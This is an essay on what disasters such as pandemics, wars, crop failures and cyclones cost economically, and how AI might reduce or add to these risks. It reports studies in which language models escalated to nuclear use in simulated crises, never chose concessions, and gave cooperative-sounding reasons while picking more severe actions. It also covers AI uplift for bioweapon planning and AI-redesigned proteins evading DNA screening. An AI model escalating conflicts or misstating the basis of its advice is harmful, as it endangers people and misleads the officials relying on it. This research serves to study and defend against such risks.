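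This matters less for cheap protection. If an AI warning system costs a hundredth of a percent of consumption, it hardly affects what people can spend on other dangers, so the ordinary cost-benefit test works well. The test fails for very expensive projects, or for many smaller ones together. AI is also more likely to reduce a danger than to remove it, and reducing a danger by half is worth more than half as much as removing it. With a γ of 2, people who would give up half of their consumption to remove a danger would give up a third to halve its probability.

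### Deaths, unequal losses and future people

Barro's estimate covers only lost consumption, not deaths, injuries or illness. Martin and Pindyck include deaths by converting them into an equivalent loss of consumption. If people value a life at six times lifetime consumption, they would pay at least as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of death as to avoid a 5 percent fall in consumption.

The models of Barro and of Pindyck and Wang also treat a country as if everyone shared its losses equally. Suppose average consumption falls by 10 percent because one person in five loses half. With a γ of 4, someone who didn't know which group they would be in would consider this as bad as losing 25 percent for certain. Insurance and government support can spread such losses, but they may fail in a war or a financial collapse.

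These estimates give little weight to people not yet born. Barro discounts future well-being by 5.2 percent a year, a rate he chose to match interest rates, so well-being 50 years from now counts only 8 percent as much as well-being today. Some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue on ethical grounds that the rate should be zero. Martin and Pindyck treat it as a choice for policymakers, and in their calculations the best set of catastrophes to avert changes with the rate. Barro's model also keeps the population constant, so it gives no weight to people who would never be born because of a disaster. This omission matters most for risks of human extinction, including any from AI.

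## Pandemics: what they cost and what AI changes

Influenza appears in Barro and Ursúa's list of disasters only with a question mark, because the pandemic of 1918–20 overlapped with the end of the First World War. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, separated the effects of the two, which hit different countries hardest. India lost 5.2 percent of its population to the flu but very few soldiers in combat for its size. Germany lost 0.8 percent to the flu and 2.7 percent in combat. The study compared both death rates with yearly growth in 42 countries from 1901 to 1929.

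The 1918–20 flu killed about 40 million people, or 2.1 percent of the world's population. In the typical country, a death rate of that size was associated with a fall of about 6 percent in GDP per person and 8 percent in consumption. The average combat death rate in World War I was associated with an 8.4 percent fall in GDP.

These estimates imply that India's GDP per person should have fallen by 15.6 percent, close to the actual fall of 14.6 percent. They explain little of the American slump, in which GDP per person fell by 12 percent between 1918 and 1921. Given the US death rate, they imply a fall of only 1.5 percent, and the steepest drop came in 1921, well after most of the deaths.

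It is unclear how much of the loss lasted. The central estimates imply that GDP recovered completely and that a little under half of the fall in consumption was permanent. But the margins of error are so wide that the GDP loss could have been entirely temporary or entirely permanent.

### When a catastrophe raises income per person

The Black Death killed about 30 percent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century (cited in Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023, *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*). Income per person then rose in Britain and the Netherlands.

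The plague raised income per person because it killed people but left the land intact. Suppose a farming economy has a fixed amount of land, and a 1 percent fall in the number of workers lowers output by 0.6 percent. If 30 percent of the people die, output falls by 19 percent, because 0.7^0.6 is about 0.81. Since 30 percent fewer people share that output, income per person rises by 15 percent.

Spain had no such gain. *The Rise and Fall of Spain* (Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura, 2013) argues that the country was thinly populated and already had plenty of land, so losing people brought little benefit and damaged the trade that towns depended on.

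By the measure this growth comparison uses, preventing the Black Death would have made the British poorer. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a disease mainly kills retired people, since their deaths reduce the population without reducing output much. The 1918 flu was unusual in killing many healthy young adults. Barro and colleagues give this as a reason to expect more economic damage from it than from a disease that kills as many people but mostly the old and the very young.

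### Why Covid-19 cost more output than the 1918 flu

Relative to world population, Covid-19 killed about one-eighteenth as many people per year as the 1918 flu. Yet Glennerster and colleagues estimate that Covid reduced world GDP by 3.6 percent a year and the flu by 2 percent. Much of the Covid loss came from countries cutting back activity, especially travel and commerce, to slow the disease, as Barro and colleagues noted in spring 2020.

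The usual figure for COVID-19's total cost is the IMF's 2022 estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, compared with pre-pandemic forecasts. This doesn't measure permanent loss, because a running total would be large even if every country had returned to its old path by 2024. The clearest lasting damage is to education. World Bank researchers estimated that school closures will cost pupils $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings, and most of that loss will appear in GDP only over their working lives.

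### How often severe epidemics happen

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity as yearly deaths per thousand people in the world. The record stops in 1945 because they left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended. To estimate the risk today, they used the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019.

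The distribution of epidemic intensity has a very fat tail. Among large epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The study estimated that an epidemic like the 1918 flu should now occur about once in 400 years, and one like Covid once in 59. According to the study, new diseases could emerge three times as often as people change the environment, in which case an epidemic like the 1918 flu would occur once in 127 years.

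Using a version of these estimates corrected in 2023, Glennerster and colleagues found that a pandemic at least as severe as Covid should occur about once every 105 years. Their formula implies a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu roughly once every 800 years. The correction halved the estimated risk, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

They then combined the frequencies with estimates of what pandemics cost. World losses came to $712 billion a year, of which deaths account for 73 percent, lost output for 16 percent and lost learning for 11 percent. The output share is $112 billion, averaged over a future in which the world economy keeps growing. For an economy the size of 2021's, it is about $67 billion, or 0.07 percent of world GDP.

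If countries never regained any of that output, pandemics would lower long-run growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the disaster drag of 0.28 to 0.42 points estimated earlier.

The estimate of 0.07 points could easily be too low. It rests on a formula fitted to five outbreaks (the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid). Under this formula, an epidemic ten times as deadly costs about three times as much output. The formula fits well overall because the outbreaks range from tiny to enormous, but it fits the two largest badly. It implies a yearly loss of 1.2 percent of world GDP for Covid, a third of the actual figure, and 4.7 percent for the 1918 flu, more than twice the actual figure. If future pandemics, like Covid, cost three times what the formula implies, they would lower growth by about 0.2 points a year.

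Expected output losses also barely reflect the worst pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues assumed that no pandemic would be more intense than the highest credible estimate for 1918. When they removed that limit, the expected cost of deaths rose from $519 billion to $1,283 billion a year, while expected output losses rose only from $112 billion to $118 billion. Extreme pandemics account for most of the expected cost of deaths but add little to expected output losses because, in their formula, deaths grow faster with intensity than the odds shrink, while output losses grow more slowly.

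### From the first case to a vaccine

AI can help at every stage of an outbreak response, but the stages where it helps most accounted for little of the response time in 2020.

**Detection.** Software can search news reports, clinic records and genetic traces in sewage for signs of an unusual disease. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to do this, warned its customers about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The World Health Organization learned of the cluster the same day and declared an international emergency a month later. Most of the delay in this case came after the warning, though earlier detection would be very valuable for a disease that spreads unnoticed for weeks.

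Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020. AI can now quickly predict the shapes of a virus's proteins from its genome, which shows researchers where an antibody might attach. But doctors still have to observe patients to learn how often infected people die and how many spread the disease without symptoms.

**Design.** Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published, so faster design would have saved almost no time. AI is more likely to help by producing better candidates. In a 2025 Stanford project, for example, a team of AI agents designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the Covid virus, two of which bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. Computational design could also produce vaccines before an outbreak starts. *Efficacy and potential human and economic impact of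 a broadly protective betacoronavirus* describes a computer-designed vaccine that protected mice from lethal infection with several coronaviruses. Having such a vaccine already tested in people and stockpiled would save far more time than designing one faster.

Covid-19 vaccination campaigns began 332 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and testing took most of that time. Over the past two decades, about 70 percent of vaccine programmes have failed in clinical trials. If AI identified weak candidates earlier, developers would waste less time and money on them. AI can also help choose trial sites and prepare the paperwork for regulators. But volunteers' immune systems take weeks to respond to a dose, and a trial that measures protection has to wait until enough participants have caught the disease.

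It took about two years from the detection of Covid to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's population. Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that delay to expanding production after approval. Production lines take months to set up, technicians at each site have to learn by doing, and regulators must approve every facility separately. At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month. At that rate, making two doses each for 70 percent of people would take more than a year and a half. AI could improve yields and spot faults, but it can't make up for a lack of factories.

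**Uptake.** Health services still have to deliver the doses, and people have to accept them. AI can help find people who have missed an appointment and answer their questions in their own language. But it also makes false claims about vaccines easier to produce.

Two organisations that promote faster vaccines recently identified similar limits. The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a dangerous pathogen. In *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, says that fragmented funding, uneven preparation by regulators and poor coordination between emergencies are holding the mission back. The mission's secretariat, IPPS (2026), also contrasts advancing science with the political and economic foundations that preparedness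 needs.

### What a faster vaccine would be worth

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled what would have happened if every country had started vaccinating 232 days earlier. CEPI funded the study. The results depend on whether governments would have used the vaccines to save more lives or to lift restrictions sooner:

| | Deaths averted, same restrictions | Deaths averted, restrictions lifted sooner | Fewer days of restrictions per country |
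|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days | 8.3 million | 5.8 million | 70 |
| Vaccine in 100 days, more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.0 million | 9.2 million | 133 |

More than half of the 8.3 million deaths averted would have been in lower-middle-income countries, many of which received vaccines too late for the wave caused by the delta variant.

The first row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that each country's vaccination campaign would have gone just as it did, only 232 days earlier. But manufacturers spent part of 2020 preparing to produce vaccines while the trials were still running. If the trials had ended in April, their factories would not have been ready, and the early campaign would have been much slower.

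Barnsley and colleagues also estimate that earlier vaccination would have prevented $1.4 trillion in lost productivity. This figure is the value of the work that people who died before retirement would have done, so it leaves out the output countries would have gained by reopening sooner.

As a rough calculation, suppose another pandemic costs $13.8 trillion of output over four years, or about $290 billion a month on average. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccines can prevent half of the remaining harm. The other half is left for treatments and other measures, or is not prevented because some people refuse vaccination. If AI brought the whole vaccination campaign forward by three months, it would save about 3 × $290 billion × 0.5, or $430 billion, which is around 0.45 percent of a year's world output.

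A pandemic like this has about a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, so the expected saving is $4.3 billion a year, or less than 0.005 percent of world output. That would easily pay for some software but would barely show up in growth figures. The three months could be worth several times more if they came at the worst point of the pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having the vaccine capacity of April 2021 three months earlier would have been worth $3 trillion to the world, including lives saved. At the same 1 percent annual chance, that is still only about $30 billion a year.

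The saving also depends on moving the whole vaccination campaign earlier. If AI shortened the trials by three months but factories still needed the same time to expand, most people would get their doses on nearly the same date as before. Glennerster and colleagues therefore propose building factories in advance, at a cost of $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year. In their model, the world would reach 70 percent coverage about seven months sooner in the next serious pandemic, for a net gain of about $500 billion compared with waiting. AI and spare factories would make each other more valuable, since faster trials help most when production can begin at once.

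Companies have little reason to build that capacity themselves. Covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while an extra course of yearly production capacity was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. Political pressure keeps prices low in an emergency, and companies paid a fixed price per dose earn nothing extra for delivering it sooner. This fairly strongly supports the weak form of the claim, at least for pandemic tools whose main benefit is speed.

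### The risk that AI helps someone start a pandemic

The historical record covers natural outbreaks, so it provides no evidence about how likely a deliberate one is. AI could raise that likelihood by giving more people knowledge that only specialists have now.

AI companies began treating this as a practical concern in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. The model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, describes a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system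 could help a novice cause severe harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported in 2025 that models made novices more likely to write workable plans for difficult laboratory tasks in virology.

A good written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site tested whether AI helped 153 novices do the work in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about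 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error included no effect.

The trial is the best evidence that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. It also tested novices rather than trained biologists, who might gain more from advice because they already have the skills.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate systems that block harmful answers, and suspend suspicious accounts. These measures also obstruct some legitimate research, so companies have started giving vetted scientists wider access. They don't reliably prevent misuse of models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

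Another defence is to stop people from buying the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software often missed them. They then worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. It is encouraging that researchers found the gap first, but the fix only helps at companies that use the updated software.

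### Whether defence or attack gains more

Defenders have more money, better laboratories and far more people than any likely attacker, and they can use the strongest AI models openly. Many of their measures work against any pathogen, natural or engineered. An attacker still has to complete a long series of physical steps, and failing at any one can end the attempt.

But most of the steps that AI can't shorten are on the defenders' side. An attacker doesn't need clinical trials, regulatory approval or public trust. Defenders also have to manufacture vaccines, whereas a virus copies itself. If AI speeds up the intellectual work equally for both sides, defenders could design excellent vaccines that still reach most people too late.

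A small added risk of deliberate pandemics would cancel a large benefit from AI. Suppose AI reduced the harm from every pandemic by a quarter, and the yearly chance of a natural pandemic as bad as Covid was 1 percent. The benefit would disappear if AI also added a 0.33 percent yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic of the same size, or about one every 300 years. If the deliberate pandemic were ten times as deadly, one every 3,000 years would cancel the lives saved.

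Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to say whether AI helps or harms on balance. Spare factories and stored vaccines would improve the balance by shortening the defenders' slowest steps, and universal screening of DNA synthesis orders would add an obstacle for attackers. All three depend mainly on governments paying for them or requiring them before an outbreak begins.

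## Wars: what they cost and what AI changes

Wars caused more of the lasting losses in the historical record than all other disasters combined, so AI could have prevented most of those losses only by making wars rarer or less destructive.

### What a war does to output

Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, identified 694 cases since 1870 in which a war began on a country's soil. About a third were wars between states, and most of the rest were civil or colonial wars. For the wars between states, they mapped 1,737 battles to separate the countries where fighting took place from those that only sent troops. They measured each war's intensity by its casualties (the dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the local population, then tracked the economies of 60 countries after wars began. The table shows their estimates for a war with casualties equal to 2 percent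 of the population.

| Country | Output compared with its earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Where the fighting takes place | Almost 10% lower after four years, about 5% lower after eight |
| Other combatants | No clear change |
| Outside the war, with imports from the war zone worth 3% of GDP | About 2% lower |
| Outside the war, with no such imports | No clear change |

Where the fighting takes place, prices rise by about 20 percent and output takes about 12 years to recover, although half of all wars last two years or less. Destroyed buildings and machines account for little of the fall in output. The capital stock shrinks by a little over 4 percent, which would lower output by about 1.5 percent if capital makes up a third of costs. Measured total factor productivity falls sharply, as it tends to when fighting cuts off suppliers and closes roads.

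A typical war does much less damage than this, because a few terrible wars raise the average. Mean casualties are 1.65 percent of the population, but the median is 0.15 percent. Output losses grow roughly in proportion to casualties, so the median war would lower output by less than 1 percent. An earlier version of the study (Federle, Meier and colleagues 2024) covered only large wars between states and found a 30 percent fall in output. In that sample, a country had a 1.3 percent chance each year of a war within its borders (Schularick 2024).

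Economic trouble can also cause wars, which would make the estimates misleading. Federle and colleagues found that growth was usually steady before wars between states. Their results barely changed when they removed six wars that governments seemed to have started partly because of a slump. But growth was already weak before most civil and colonial wars, so some of the later losses might have happened without the fighting.

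The best recent estimates for wars since 1946, most of them civil wars, come from Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, who compared countries in conflict with countries at peace. Output fell by about 3 percent when fighting began and was about 7 percent lower within five years. Losses were somewhat larger in conflicts within states than between them, and they remained after a decade. Fighting resumed within five years in about 40 percent of the cases where it had stopped, and output in those countries did not recover.

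Whether output recovers after a war makes a large difference to long-run growth. If output follows the path Federle and colleagues estimate, a war costs a total of about 60 percent of one year's output, spread over 12 years. One such war every 50 years would make a country about 1.2 percent poorer on average without lowering its long-run growth. If the 7 percent loss were permanent, a war every 50 years would lower growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year. Recovery depends heavily on whether peace lasts. Balima and colleagues found that even when it does, the rebound is usually modest compared with the wartime losses, though it varies widely between countries.

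The costs of the war in Ukraine spread to other countries. In 2024 the German science news service idw published a forecast by Federle's team that Ukraine would lose about $120 billion of output by 2026, along with more than $950 billion of its capital stock. Countries outside the war would lose about $250 billion of output, including $70 billion in the European Union. Their total output loss would exceed Ukraine's because their combined economies are so much larger.

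The forecast for Ukraine now looks too low. Ukraine's GDP was about $200 billion before the invasion and fell by nearly 30 percent in 2022. Losses at that rate would pass $120 billion in just over two years. Russia's economy held up well at first, as the economies of countries that fight abroad often do. Balima and colleagues report that inflation and labor shortages had markedly slowed its growth by late 2024.

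### Why wars begin when both sides would gain from a deal

Since war destroys so much, both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects how the war would probably end. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) shows that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions.

Suppose two countries want the same territory, worth $100 billion. The first has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, which would cost each side $10 billion. Fighting is worth $50 billion to the first country (60 − 10) and $30 billion to the second (40 − 10). Both would therefore prefer to war any deal that gives the first country between $50 billion and $70 billion. The width of that range equals the combined cost of fighting, which is why Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, calls the cost of war a crucial quantity to measure.

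Fearon argues that rational governments can still miss such a deal for two reasons. One is private information. Suppose the first country knows its chance of winning is 85 percent, but the second country still believes it is 60 percent. The first will reject anything below $75 billion, and the second will offer at most $70 billion. The first country can't simply announce its strength, because a weak country would make the same claim to get a better deal. It could prove its strength by revealing its weapons and plans, but that might help the enemy counter them.

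Fearon's examples include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many Russians thought little of Japan's army, and one historian he cites suggests that Japanese secrecy was partly responsible. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, judged Japan's strength more accurately.

The other reason is that a country may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose both sides know that the first country's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 percent next year, and that nearly all of the territory's value lies in the years after that. Next year the first country could gain $80 billion by fighting, so it would accept no deal that left its rival more than $20 billion. The rival can expect $30 billion by fighting now. The first country could promise it $35 billion, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it became stronger, and no court could enforce it. In this example, war becomes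 tempting to the rival when the expected shift in power (30 points) exceeds the combined cost of fighting (20 points).

Powell (2006) thinks commitment problems explain more wars than they first appear to. He argues that even when two sides are fighting over something they can't divide, such as a holy site, they could draw lots for it if each trusted the other to accept the result.

History partly supports the second explanation. Federle and colleagues list an average of three main reasons for each war between states. Shifts in power, or arms build-ups that frightened a neighbour, appear in 37 wars, about half. Nationalism appears in 57, and it fits the bargaining model less well. Fearon's model also leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their people bear the costs. He still considers such leaders very important in practice, and better information would do little to restrain them.

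### How AI affects each cause

AI can already help analysts find tanks and supply convoys in satellite images. If rivals could see each other's forces more clearly, they would disagree less about who would win a war. But images show little about how much a government is willing to lose, and governments also have good reasons to use AI to deceive each other.

AI also creates a new kind of hidden military strength, because the same chips and models can serve a bank or an army. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that countries could verify limits on military AI only by looking deep into each other's military and commercial secrets.

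In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. Brundage replies that racing itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, which seems unlikely while each side thinks secrecy could help it win.

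Fast, uneven progress could also make the commitment problem worse. If a government expects AI to give a rival lasting military superiority, it has a reason to attack before that happens. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this a significant risk.

Fearon's own essay in the collection is more reassuring about countries with nuclear weapons. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it could never test realistically. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. He therefore doubts that even a large lead in AI would make it safe to invade a nuclear power. In the bargaining example, war would remain so destructive that even a large shift in power would not make fighting worthwhile.

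There are two important exceptions. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if the strike were impossible. A country could also sabotage a rival's data centres without starting a full war. Because the attacker loses much less in a covert attack than in a war, a much smaller shift in power could make one tempting. RAND researchers therefore recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would gain less.

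Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have less protection. If one of two such neighbours gained AI-guided weapons several years before the other, the commitment problem could be as severe as in the example. Overall, AI seems more likely to worsen the commitment problem between rival states than to solve their information problem.

### Forecasting conflicts

Forecasting is the most developed use of AI for preventing wars. VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, predicts battle deaths for each month up to three years ahead. It makes forecasts for whole countries and, in some regions, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. It combines several machine-learning models based on patterns in past violence, politics and living conditions.

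The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh also use news reports. One model sorts millions of articles into topics, such as elections or the economy, and a second learns which changes in coverage tend to come before violence.

Conflict forecasting systems are much better at predicting that a conflict will continue than that a new one will start. Recent violence is such a strong guide that it is often hard to build a complex model that beats simply assuming next month will resemble this one. In countries that have been peaceful for years, that assumption would never produce a warning. News reports improve forecasts most in these countries, but new wars are so rare that most warnings from even a good model are false alarms.

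For example, suppose 100 peaceful countries each have a 1 percent yearly chance of war. Each year, a model issues warnings for the ten that seem most at risk, and 60 percent of the wars start in countries with a warning. Over ten years there would be about ten wars and 100 warnings. Six of the warnings would be right and 94 would be false alarms, while four wars would start without a warning.

Federle and colleagues found that data on past growth improved predictions of civil and colonial wars but not of wars between states. This limits what forecasting can add to long-run growth, because the two world wars, both fought between states, caused most of the war losses in the historical record.

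Early action could still save far more than it costs where civil war is likely. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* that each dollar spent on prevention saves $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in countries with it.

A rough calculation shows how returns can be so high. Suppose a country with a GDP of $50 billion has a 5 percent yearly chance of a war that would cost 60 percent of a year's output, or $30 billion. Reducing that chance to 4 percent would save an average of $300 million a year, so a programme that achieved this for $10 million would return $30 per dollar. But if the programme reduced the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save $3 million, less than it cost. Economists know much more about what wars cost than about how well any programme prevents them, so estimates of these returns are very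 uncertain.

There is no well-documented case of a computer forecast preventing a war. Such a case would be hard to prove, since a war that never starts looks the same whether a warning stopped it or the forecast was wrong. Even accurate warnings may not prevent a war. The United States publicly warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. The most promising places to act may be countries where a war has just ended, because the risk of renewed war is high and officials don't need AI to identify these countries. AI could help officials decide which districts need peacekeepers or aid first.

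### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may also ask language models for advice during a crisis. Several research teams have tested what the models would recommend.

The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises that could escalate. They varied the country the model was advising and the wording of some questions, then asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

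In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers. They chose to threaten or use them in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. On average, that share was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in military policy.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could easily mistake a chance result for considered advice. But the test doesn't show whether human experts would be more consistent, because Jensen and colleagues didn't give them the same questions. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of responses and couldn't ask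 for more information.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play against each other. In each round, both players chose whether to attack. A player did best by attacking a peaceful rival, second best when neither attacked, third best when both attacked, and worst when only the rival attacked. War broke out in 65 percent of games, almost always in the first round. The share rose to 81 percent with three players and to 100 percent when the players knew which round would be the last. It fell to 42.5 percent when they could send each other messages.

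Messages had an effect even though players were free to lie, which suggests that a channel for reassurance can help when promises can't be enforced. But Chupilkin warns that the results may not apply to real governments.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, including a crisis over Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The students were not experienced officials, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, though their stated reasons were mostly about cooperation and stability. A model's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how forceful its advice is.

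The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

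GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne's games produced far more nuclear use than the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, partly because each game gave the models many chances to escalate. Games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in about 28 percent of games. The rest of the difference is probably due to the setting. Payne's models faced an opponent that also escalated, and nearly every game ended with one side's outright defeat.

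Earlier studies raised similar concerns. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. All of these experiments tested general-purpose models, and a system built for a defence ministry could behave quite differently.

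### Faster decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all but Israel and North Korea, have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These commitments don't stop AI from shaping the reports and options that leaders see, and they don't cover other weapons. Armed forces already use AI to search images and suggest targets, and some drones can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts off their operator.

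Speed is valuable in defence, because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, but it is more dangerous when a warning is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A system that responded automatically would have left no time for that judgment.

In Payne's games, accidents made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen, and its opponent was not told. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear attack twice, and both times an accident had escalated a choice that was already extreme. Leaders who have a few hours can try to explain such a mistake to the other side, but automated systems that respond within seconds would leave them no time. Governments could agree to build delays into those systems,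 but each would have to trust its rival not to remove them in a crisis.

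## Crop failures and extreme weather

In a country where farming makes up 40 percent of GDP, slightly less than its share in medieval England, a one-fifth drop in the harvest lowers GDP by 8 percent. In today's low-income countries, farming is about a quarter of GDP, so the same drop lowers GDP by about 5 percent. India, where the share is about 16 percent, would lose around 3 percent. In most rich countries, farming is between 1 and 2 percent of GDP, and the loss is about 0.3 percent.

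### Why harvests matter more than their share of GDP

Valuing a lost harvest at the usual price of food understates the damage, because people who run short of food will pay far more than that. At the usual price, a rich country could lose its entire harvest without coming near the 10 percent fall that counts as an economic disaster.

Suppose the price of grain has to rise by 4 percent for people to eat 1 percent less. A harvest that is 10 percent short then raises the price by about 40 percent, unless imports or stored grain fill the gap. A family that spends half its income on grain would need 20 percent more income to eat as before, while a family that spends a twentieth would need only 2 percent more. Farmers who have grain left to sell may gain from the higher price, but those who lost their crop must buy food when it is most expensive. According to the economists Burlig, Jina and colleagues,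 67 percent of the world's poor depend on agriculture.

A family that struggles to buy food after a crop failure may sell its livestock or take its children out of school, which can lower its income long after food prices return to normal. Crop failures may also contribute to civil wars. Federle and colleagues found that growth was already weak before most civil wars. A bad harvest is an obvious cause of weak growth in a farming economy.

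Crop failures that don't lead to famine or war probably account for little of the growth lost to disasters, because incomes can recover quickly, as they did in Crafts and Mills's British data. Preventing them would improve welfare more than growth.

### Whether storms do lasting damage

A drought usually leaves the land usable the next year, but a storm can destroy homes, roads and power lines that take years to replace. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) reconstructs every country's exposure to about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008, and uses the year-to-year differences in exposure to estimate how storms affected later growth.

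Hsiang and Jina found that a cyclone worse than 90 percent of those in their data left income per person 7.4 percent lower two decades later, a loss equal to 3.7 years of average growth. They found no sign that rebuilding with newer equipment made countries richer, or that the losses faded within 20 years.

If the loss is permanent, one such storm every 50 years lowers growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year, and one every ten years lowers it by about 0.77 points. The earlier estimate of 0.28 to 0.42 points for all disasters largely omits these losses because each is smaller than 10 percent and builds up slowly.

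The estimate is also fragile because the loss builds up slowly. A loss of 7.4 percent over 20 years is less than 0.4 percent a year, while growth in most countries varies by several percentage points from year to year. A small error in the assumed trend could add up to a large false loss over two decades.

In 2013, the economists Eduardo Cavallo, Sebastian Galiani, Ilan Noy and Juan Pantano compared countries that had suffered very deadly natural disasters with weighted averages of similar countries that had not. Unlike Hsiang and Jina, they found that only extremely large disasters lowered output in the long run, and that result came from Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions followed the disasters. But they ranked disasters by deaths and included earthquakes, so their study doesn't directly test Hsiang and Jina's result. Lasting damage is plausible for small countries that cyclones hit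 repeatedly, but the 7.4 percent estimate is too uncertain to apply everywhere.

### How AI forecasts the weather

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use physics equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, which requires a supercomputer. AI weather models instead learn from records of past weather, mostly a reconstruction called ERA5 that combines old observations with a physics-based model. During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state a few hours later. The training software adjusts the network to reduce its errors, repeating the process across decades of weather data. To forecast further ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

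A trained AI weather model needs very little computing time to run. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Forecasters can therefore run it many times to see a range of possible outcomes, called an ensemble. Google DeepMind ran 50 versions of each cyclone forecast in 2025 and now runs 1,000.

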